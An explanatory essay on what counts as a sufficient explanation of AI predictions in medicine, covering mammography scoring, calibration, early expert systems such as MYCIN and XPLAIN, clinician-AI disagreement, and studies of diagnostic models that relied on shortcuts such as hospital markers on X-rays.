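# Explaining AI predictions in medical diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions: what counts as a sufficient explanation

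## What is a black-box prediction, and what would explain it?

A black-box prediction is the output of a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even if they can see every number inside it. The output might be the probability that a scan shows cancer, that a borrower will default or that a defendant will reoffend. Researchers, doctors and lawmakers disagree about what else the person acting on that probability needs. Some want the reasons behind each output, while others think thorough testing is enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on the medical side of the dispute and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one over the six years the publications span.

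### From a mammogram to a number

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have one every few years (every three in the UK), and a trained reader decides from the images whether to recall each woman for further tests. AI models for this task went from proof of concept to randomised trials within a decade, as Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues report in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

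The system in *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) is a fair example. It takes the current images, the woman's age, the images from her previous mammogram and the radiologist's assessment of that earlier exam. Deep-learning models analyse each image separately. A second-stage model then combines their results into one probability of cancer for the whole exam, in about a minute.

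A deep-learning model is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one to detect breast cancer, developers collect old mammograms and label each one "cancer" or "no cancer". The model takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and computes a number between 0 and 1. If the label is "cancer" and the number is 0.3, the error is large. The training procedure calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, then shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many passes through the collection, the model mostly gives high numbers for cancers and low numbers for healthy breasts. The developers then freeze the weights and test the model on exams not used in training. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) describes a network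 that drew on more than 200,000 exams, with biopsies to confirm the labels.

Training labels can contain very little information. *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Early Detection on Screening Mammography* (2017) describes a training method that can use images labelled only with cancer status, without the tumour's location. Such labels don't include terms like "mass" or "calcification", so we shouldn't expect a model trained only on them to use those terms in its output.

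A model can be a black box even if nothing about it is secret. Its developers can print every weight and every intermediate sum for a given patient, but the printout would be so long and unwieldy that, as *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* points out, even a complete description of the workings would be unintelligible to a human reader.

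### What the score measures

Scores from different products can mean different things. One commercial system, Transpara, gives each exam a whole number from 1 to 10. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* explains that the manufacturer set the scale so that about a tenth of normal exams fall in each category. A 10 therefore places an exam in roughly the most suspicious tenth, and most women with a 10 in ordinary screening do not have cancer. The ranking is still informative. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which used a sample with extra cancers, 79.9% of the 1,254 cancers scored 10, though 26 scored 1. Another product gives each breast a suspicion score from 0 to 100%, and *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* followed the vendor's advice and counted anything above 10% as a recall.

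That cut-off is a threshold, and two standard measures of accuracy depend on it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. With a lower threshold, the model catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, measured both for a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five services of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. (The sensitivities look low because the study also counted cancers that came to light up to 39 months later. If only the cancers that screening found at the time count, the AI's figure is 91.3%.)

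The sample included 2,001 women with cancer and 113,972 without. The AI flagged about 1,080 of the women with cancer and about 6,500 of the others, so roughly one in seven flagged women had cancer or was diagnosed with it during follow-up. The ratio was nearly the same for the human reader.

Calibration, a separate property, means that a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% have the disease. Researchers check this by grouping patients by predicted probability and plotting the predictions against what happened. *Preoperative risk score for malignancy in Bethesda III thyroid nodules* reports a slope of 0.91 from such a check of a thyroid cancer score, where perfect agreement would give a slope of 1.

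A model can rank patients well even when its scores don't mean what its users assume. Kelly and colleagues found a version of this problem when they tested their system at 12 London breast screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold for flagging women using data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still separated cancers from non-cancers as well as before, with a 0.98 chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer would score higher than a randomly chosen one without. The threshold no longer worked, so the team reset it.

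They met a humbler obstacle too. The NHS screening software requires an "assessment reason" for every recall, and the AI does not supply one.

### MYCIN, and reasons a doctor could read

Computer scientists were trying to fill that sort of gap in the 1970s, when a Stanford group built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning a program made of rules that its authors had drawn from specialists. One of its rules, in plain English, is that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. A doctor can read that rule, apply it by hand and disagree with it. This makes MYCIN an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough that its actual calculation can serve as the explanation.

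*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, the program's principal author, added a command that displayed the current rule in computer code, and the group then noticed that the same rule in English would be useful to physicians. In a 1973 essay, G. Anthony Gorry of MIT argued that a medical program must explain the reasons for its actions in terms a physician can understand, and must identify its steps and facts so that an expert can correct them.

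*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands, WHY and HOW, that a physician can use to question a medical program. In one example, the program displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program then lists what it has already established about the organism (its stain, shape and use of oxygen) and the rule it is applying: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the goal that the rule serves. HOW shows the grounds for an earlier conclusion, which sometimes trace back to information the physician entered (the reply is "You said so").

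WHY and HOW explain one prediction. Scott and colleagues also built a facility for questions about MYCIN's knowledge in general, such as how it determines that an organism might be streptococcus, or which drugs are its candidates for treating *E. coli*. These answers help to explain the whole model. Similarly, a good explanation of why this woman's mammogram score is high may not explain which features of a breast image raise scores in general, or vice versa.

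MYCIN also performed well. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues had eight outside specialists rate prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases. The specialists did not know that a program had written some of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. Ten cases is very few, but the result suggests that MYCIN's readable reasoning did not make its advice worse.

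Physicians in the early 1980s seem to have wanted consulting programs to be both accurate and able to explain their decisions, but to have cared more about explanation. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate what such a program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis was near the bottom, at −0.45. More than half the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were not a random sample, although the survey found no marked differences between groups of physicians on these ratings.

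### Explaining the model and explaining the medicine

MYCIN's explanations had a hole in them, which showed when William Clancey tried to use the program to teach medical students. In Clancey, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule. It could not supply the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, because that fact was nowhere in the program. The citation explains the model completely and the medicine not at all. (Clancey adds that physicians often cannot justify the rules they follow either, or can do so only slowly and tentatively.)

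William Swartout, then at MIT, worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask whatever questions occurred to them. Some asked about method, such as how the program calculated a target, and it could answer by translating its own code into English. It could not answer questions that asked for a justification, such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows that the program could state its rule of setting a reduction factor to 0.75 if the calcium level in the blood was above 10. But only the programmer had known why calcium mattered, and Swartout compared the program to someone who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking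 powder.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argued that a consulting program should explain what it is doing and also justify it, by showing that its actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". A physician who consults a human expert may ask whether the expert considered some factor, or how much a finding affected the conclusion, and expects an answer based on sound medical knowledge. Swartout thought most physicians would reject a program that takes in data and returns a conclusion but can't answer such questions.

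His own system, XPLAIN, met the demand by keeping the programmer's knowledge. It started with a store of medical facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. It also had a store of treatment principles, such as that the dose should be reduced if a patient has a condition that worsens a drug's dangers. XPLAIN generated the advice program from these and recorded each step, so a physician who asked why the program needed the potassium level got the causal explanation along with the rule.

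XPLAIN relied on a record of how its program was derived from medical principles. A deep learning model for mammography has no such record, because its weights come from fitting labeled examples, not from a programmer's reasoning about medicine.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual recourse is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the black box has given its output. It may be a heat map over the image or a simpler model that imitates the black box. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, considers these explanations useful. But she notes, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that in a sense such "explanations must be wrong", because a simple model that matched the complex one exactly would be the same model.

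We need to ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually drove the model's output, and whether it is plausible, meaning that it sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Swartout's work on digitalis illustrates how an explanation can be persuasive but inaccurate. The simplest way to make a program explain itself is to store a sentence beside each piece of code and display it when the code runs. But Swartout warned that a programmer can change the code and the sentence independently. Suppose someone deletes the calcium adjustment and lowers every dose for some other reason, but leaves the stored sentence "Dose reduced because of high calcium." A cardiologist would accept this explanation because it is medically sound, even though it no longer describes what the program does. The line about setting a factor to 0.75 is accurate because it came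 straight from the code, but it would persuade only people who already knew the pharmacology.

### Three senses of "sufficient"

People who ask whether an explanation is sufficient may have any of three standards in mind. Later sections take up each of them.

One standard for sufficiency is logical. The technical literature defines a sufficient reason as a smallest set of input features that determines the output whatever the other features are. For example, the digitalis program set the calcium factor to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium level was above 10 or if the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. A level above 10 is a sufficient reason for that factor because no other fact about the patient could change it. Intravenous calcium is another, but neither reason shows that 0.75 is an appropriate value.

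By a practical standard, an explanation is sufficient if it gives a person enough information to decide well. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand a program's conclusion and its basis well enough to accept responsibility for acting on it. How much they need to understand depends on the decision. The tetracycline rule determines MYCIN's output for a seven-year-old, but a doctor with no good alternative drug would still need to know that the harm to be avoided is stained teeth and not, say, heart failure.

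Under the remaining standard, which is legal, an explanation is sufficient if it fulfills a statutory duty. Gerdes cites two European examples. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Neither requirement refers to a smallest set of features, and a hospital could conceivably satisfy both with a document that no doctor consults when deciding whether to recall a patient.

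## Why is a cancer score alone not enough for a clinician?

People who object to bare scores tend to complain that the clinician can't see inside the model. This complaint includes at least four claims: a clinician who has only the score cannot combine it with other evidence, settle a disagreement with the model, choose the next step or justify the decision afterwards. Some of these problems call for an explanation, meaning an account of what drove the output. Others could be solved with better documentation, such as a list of the model's inputs or a table of its error rates.

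### Combining the score with other evidence

Suppose a model gives a woman a 1% chance of breast cancer. Her doctor knows that she has a risk factor with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as common among women with the disease as among women without it. To combine the two, the doctor converts the 1% chance to odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies by 3. The result is odds of 3 to 99, or 3 chances in 102, which is about 2.9%.

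That answer is right only if the model did not use the risk factor. If it did, the chance is still 1%, because the 1% already includes the factor, so multiplying would count it twice.

The usual threshold for a biopsy lies between those two answers. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes BI-RADS, a standard set of terms and categories for breast imaging reports. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) calls for another mammogram in six months if the likelihood of cancer is up to 2%, and a tissue diagnosis, usually a biopsy, if it is higher. So the doctor should order a follow-up mammogram in one case and a biopsy in the other, even though the score is the same.

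The example is simplified, because BI-RADS categories apply to findings that a radiologist has assessed, not to raw scores. The 2% is also an upper limit, not a typical risk. Radiology Business' *'Probably benign' BI-RADS 3 category has high utilization, low cancer yield* describes a study of more than 3 million diagnostic mammograms, in which 0.91% of the women in the six-month category who had adequate follow-up turned out to have cancer.

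A list of inputs would often settle the matter. The inputs of the system for reducing false positives, described earlier, do not include family history, so a doctor could reasonably treat it as new evidence. (Even here there is a possible leak, since the radiologist whose earlier assessment the system uses may have known about an affected relative.)

Cases are harder when the model has part of the information. Suppose the risk factor tends to go with dense breast tissue, which is visible on a mammogram. The score then already includes some of the factor's likelihood ratio of 3, and the remaining ratio is probably somewhere between 1 and 3. The doctor needs to know whether it exceeds about 2.02, the ratio needed to raise a 1% chance above 2%. No list of inputs contains the remaining ratio. Lists also become less useful as models take in more kinds of data. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) point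 out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that the more types of evidence a system can process, the harder it is for a physician to know which factors counted for more.

An explanation might help with this, but a test would be better. The developers could take 1,000 women who have the risk factor and a score of about 1%, and count the cancers. They would find about 10 if the model had fully accounted for the factor and about 29 if it had not accounted for it at all. This checks calibration within a subgroup, and the doctor could use the result without knowing how the model works. If the risk factor is rare, there may not be enough women for the test, and the doctor would then have to rely on some explanation of how the model weights the factor.

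Averaging the doctor's estimate with the model's can give the wrong risk. If the doctor in the invented case says 2.9% and the model gives 1%, the average is just under 2%. That is wrong whether or not the model used the risk factor, and it would lead the doctor to put off a biopsy that the woman might need. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* calls this kind of procedure plausible in describing a "peer model" of collaboration, one version of which would add the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescale the total.

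### When the clinician and the model disagree

Suppose a dermatologist judges a skin lesion harmless and a model classifies it as cancer, each with about the same confidence. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, treat this as what philosophers call peer disagreement, a dispute between two equally competent parties. Human peers can explain their reasoning to each other, and *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* notes that they may detect each other's errors and blind spots as they do so. With only a score, the dermatologist has no reasoning to examine. Grote and Berens think it is hard to decide how much weight the output deserves without knowing how the algorithm produces its results. They still suggest that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because it has probably learned from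 the opinions of several experts.

Clinicians who have no good basis for deciding whether to accept a score may decide out of habit. *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians who read heart scans doubted the software rather than themselves. By contrast, *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* cites a study in which pathologists who were short of time abandoned their correct assessments for the AI's wrong ones.

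In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) use three imaginary breast cancer patients to sort conflicts between a physician and an AI system by cause. In one case, the physician has copied the wrong treatment history from the file. In another, the system has misread the images of a woman who has no complaints and reports late-stage cancer. In the third, the physician finds no cancer and the system finds early disease, but the physician can see how the system reached its result and isn't certain enough to dismiss it. They count only this last conflict as a "meaningful disagreement". They argue that such a disagreement requires the physician to be able to understand how the machine reached its diagnosis, and they compare disagreeing without that understanding to disagreeing with a parrot.

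In the other two cases, though, ordinary checks expose the error. The correct history was in the file, and the woman's lack of symptoms revealed the misreading. A clinician who has only a score can therefore still catch some errors. The difficulty arises only in conflicts where nothing in the file or the consultation counts against either side, and *The Deception of Certainty* concedes that it is questionable how often conflicts that nobody can resolve will arise.

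Known error rates help even when the AI and the human reader disagree. Kelly and colleagues' NHS study gives the sensitivity and specificity of both the AI and the first human reader. If the two make errors independently, about 610 women with cancer (2,001 × 0.541 × 0.563) and about 6,180 without (113,972 × 0.057 × 0.952) would be flagged only by the AI, so about 9% of the women in this group have cancer or receive a diagnosis during follow-up. Among women whom only the human reader flags, the figure is about 7%. Both are several times the average of 1.7%, so a clinician would have good reason to investigate in either case, even without learning which one was wrong.

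The assumption of independence is surely false, since some cancers are hard for anyone to see. But a hospital doesn't need that assumption, because it can review its past disagreements and count how many turned out to be cancer.

Kempt and colleagues object to settling disputes between physicians and AI by comparing their success rates. They worry that physicians would have to defend themselves whenever they disagreed with the AI, and would stop proposing rare diagnoses, which are the riskiest to get wrong. They criticise one proposal under which the AI would offer a diagnosis only when its confidence was well above the physician's own record for that disease. Their worry about how hospitals might use success rates seems fair, but it doesn't make those rates less informative.

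A more serious limitation is that an error rate is an average over all disagreements. If the dermatologist knows that the lesion is a scar from an old biopsy and suspects that the model has mistaken it for a tumour, they can no longer rely on that average and would need to know what the model responded to.

Another option is to ask a colleague. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement": if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's initial one, another physician should give a second opinion. Physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility with each other, but not with a diagnostic system. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a physician could get around the rule by looking at the AI's answer first and fitting the diagnosis to it. They suggest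 a system that only responds to a diagnosis the physician has already made.

Pozzi and colleagues doubt that the rule works for urgent treatment, because finding another physician takes time and that physician may favour yet another option. A few days' delay would matter much less in breast screening. They also object that the rule treats agreement as safe. Jongsma and Sand had already argued in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, and the NHS figures give that argument some support. If the AI and the first reader err independently, both miss about 520 of the 2,001 cancers, and more if they tend to miss the same ones.

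Pozzi and colleagues' main example is an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without giving drugs. Both interpret the scan the same way. Their recommendations may differ because Parker has evidence the system lacks, having seen that the patient is stable and heard the patient's fears about bleeding. Or both may have the same facts, including the earlier bleeding, but weigh the risks differently.

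I expect Parker to respond differently in these two cases. If the system had no access to the evidence, Parker can give its recommendation correspondingly less weight, and a list of inputs is enough to show what was missing. If it had the evidence but weighed it differently, Parker has to ask whose weighting is better, which requires some account of how the system reached its output. So disagreement sometimes calls for an explanation, and *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians also see explanations as especially important when results diverge. Pozzi and colleagues warn that existing explanation methods can create a false sense of justification, and they consider indicators of a system's reliability as an alternative.

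### Choosing the next step

Once a finding's likelihood of cancer is above 2%, the exact figure makes little difference to the recommended action. ACR's form recommends a tissue diagnosis at 5%, 60% and 95%. Whoever takes the tissue sample has to know where to put the needle, so a BI-RADS report gives the breast, the clock-face position, and the depth of the finding or its distance from the nipple in whole centimetres. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, note that a standard description of location helps with image-guided procedures and communication with surgeons.

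The type of abnormality also matters. Two women could each have a score of 5%, one with a mass in the breast and the other with an abnormal lymph node in the armpit. Minichetti and colleagues write that suspicious nodes typically prompt an ultrasound of the armpit and an ultrasound-guided biopsy, so a doctor who looked only at the breast would be looking in the wrong place. Calcifications (small deposits of calcium) that form fine, branching lines are much more likely to mean cancer than those that appear as hazy, formless specks.

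The right next step sometimes depends on facts that the current mammogram doesn't show. According to ACR (2025), a single widened milk duct can count as benign if the woman has no symptoms and nothing else about the duct looks suspicious. If she has symptoms, or if this is her first mammogram, radiologists should consider more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. BI-RADS also has a category for exams that a radiologist can't assess without earlier mammograms. That category has no likelihood of cancer attached, because the next step is to find the old images.

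The doctor thus needs a finding and a location, which are additional outputs and not necessarily an explanation of the score. A second program could mark suspicious areas without any connection to the model that produced the 5%, and that might be good enough for planning a biopsy. But if the biopsy is benign, the doctor needs a faithful mark, one that shows what drove the score, to know whether to stop looking. If the marked area drove the score, the benign result largely removes the concern. If something else in the image did, the doctor has tested the wrong spot and the 5% estimate still applies.

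The doctor must also know exactly what the score measures, which the model's documentation should define. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from kidney medicine. A review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, found 44 different definitions of the condition. Depending on the definition, the loss may be fairly harmless or life-threatening, and the treatments include a form of dialysis with dangerous side effects. Most of the models were described as following the same international standard, but most interpretations of that standard left out urine output, its most powerful predictor of how patients fare. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, an estimated or an ideal weight. Pierce and colleagues think accuracy is usually enough to justify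 treating today's patient, but they insist on clear definitions.

Cancer scores have the same ambiguity. A score of "1%" could mean a 1% chance that this mammogram shows a cancer or a 1% chance of a diagnosis within the next 39 months, and the first is more alarming.

### Justifying the decision

*What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* holds that medical professionals should be able to trace the steps that led to a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* argues that doctors who can't tell whether an output involves relevant uncertainties or biases will struggle to give patients the explanation they need to share in decisions.

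*When the Algorithm Speaks First* argues that a human expert differs from a deployed model, partly because the treating doctor can question a radiologist, who has to answer for the report. Doctors do already rely on judgments they can't inspect. The paper grants that an expert who recognises a lesion at a glance cannot state the grounds, and that colleagues accept the report anyway.

Explanations are relevant to the first of those but not to the second. Even with a perfect explanation of every output, a model would still not be answerable to anyone. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a "digital tumor board", a system that scores radiation, drugs and surgery as options for a breast cancer patient, partly on the basis of physicians' past decisions. If a bad recommendation harms her, those who might be to blame include the developer, the hospital and the attending doctor.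 Hospitals have this problem even without AI. In Germany, a department's head physician is legally responsible for it and the management is responsible for staff and equipment, while a patient can sue the attending doctor personally for malpractice. Bleher and Braun look for the remedy partly in regulation and in how hospitals organise responsibility.

Clinicians must defend their own decision, not the model's. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that a clinician's diligence depends on whether the decision process was reasonable, and that even a good process can have a bad outcome. It compares black-box outputs to clinical practice guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors are not considered negligent for weighing those recommendations against everything else they know about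 the patient.

The doctor in the invented case could meet that standard with only a calibrated score and knowledge of what the model used. "The model put your risk at 1%, but it doesn't take account of your family history, which roughly triples it" is a good reason for a biopsy. Kempt and colleagues add that a doctor who rejects a reasonable AI diagnosis also owes reasons for doing so, as they would if a colleague had made it. The doctor might have evidence that the model lacked, or might argue that the model classified a scar as a tumour. To give the second reason, the doctor must know what the model responded to.

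Documentation is least adequate when the score is the only reason for acting. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong on a mammogram and recalls the woman solely because the AI flagged her. The radiologist can tell her that about one in seven women the system flags has cancer or receives a diagnosis within the next few years. That may well justify the recall, and it would satisfy what the philosopher Sune Holm calls the Validation View, which holds that proper testing of the system is enough. But the radiologist still cannot tell her what is wrong with her breast.

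## Can a model be accurate for the wrong reasons?

A radiologist who calls a woman back for more tests only because an AI flagged her is relying on the model's past accuracy. That accuracy is a good guide only if the features that drove the model's scores are still associated with cancer in new patients. Researchers have found several medical models that did not meet this condition. Some relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The best-known cases are several years old, so they are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are in today's products, but they are more useful for understanding how people discover such faults.

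### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. (AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5.)

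The project rejected the neural networks because of a pattern in a less accurate but readable rule-based system. That system had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But a doctor who sent them home because of their low risk score would have denied them the treatment they needed.

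The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, since they had trained on similar data, but nobody had looked inside the networks to confirm it. The team knew several ways to repair it, such as dropping the asthma feature, but worried that they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. So the team chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

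Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from ten pairs of features:

log odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can look at each f as a graph. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common black-box method. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy here.

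The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get care earlier and more aggressively. If so, an expert can delete or redraw the graphs.

An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed any of this. The 4,352 patients set aside for testing had received the same kind of care as the rest, so low scores for asthma were accurate for them too. Testing on another hospital's patients would have given the same result if that hospital also sent people with asthma to intensive care. Correcting the asthma term would probably slightly lower the model's measured accuracy on such a test.

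The philosopher Alex John London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard treatment, and that the error lay in using it to decide who needs treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under usual care and 20% would die at home. A score of 5% is then perfectly calibrated for usual care. It could help a hospital look for groups who do badly under usual care and might benefit from more care, but it doesn't show whom to send home. London therefore wants developers to establish which decisions a dataset can support, test the system on those decisions and restrict it to them. He also warns that people may mistake the associations they can see in a readable model for causes.

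Caruana accepts much of this. One slide in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original model as correct for actuarial use. Another describes it as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

London seems right about where the error lay, and his point applies to more than asthma. Every patient's outcome depended on the care they received, so even without the asthma term, the model doesn't predict what would happen to patients at home. But the project had planned to use these data for admission decisions, and a readable rule alerted the team to the problem. A clinical trial of the admission decision might also have revealed it, though perhaps only after some patients with asthma had died at home.

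### X-rays that identified the hospital

The asthma pattern was at least a fact about patients, but models can also draw on facts about hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied such models in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Radiology reports suggested pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

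A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did much worse when the researchers tested it on each of its home sources separately, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Knowing where an X-ray came from helps only when the test combines the sources. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images.

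The networks could have used this information. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right were especially informative, but the network could identify the source from most regions of the image alone.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources varied.

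| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model that performed best on data from its own training sources performed worst on data from Indiana. This is the study's most convincing result, because the training sets were not designed to differ in any other way. The Indiana figures are rough, since that source had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and models trained on a single source did not perform significantly worse there than on data from their own source.

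Training and using a model in one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network correctly classified all 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays it was tested on as inpatient or emergency department images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

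The researchers found the fault by testing on outside data, scoring each hospital separately, and measuring how well the hospital's name alone predicted the disease. Any developer could easily copy the last two checks. The researchers also used heat maps to see how a network recognised the hospital, but they didn't need them to find the drop in accuracy.

### COVID-19 and the markers on the X-ray

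In 2020, many groups reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Positive images were scarce, so developers often took them from one source and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and images from websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. In such data, any consistent difference between the two collections predicts COVID-19 perfectly. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that many other studies took their comparison images from children aged one to five, so a model could have done well by distinguishing adults from young children.

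The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. The drop may have occurred because the training images included published figures, which show unusually obvious disease. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained. Models trained on the Spanish images, which seemed a fairer collection, also did poorly on images from other sources.

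The researchers then looked for the features the networks were using. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Heat maps are not always reliable, so this was only a lead. The researchers also trained a generative network, a model that produces images, to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

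Finally, they edited X-rays and measured how the predictions changed. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the markers did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. They also moved the patient's shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These results are for individual images, not averages, but it is hard to see how a network using only the lungs could produce them.

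Such models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave said their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. In the same source, Janizek warned that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

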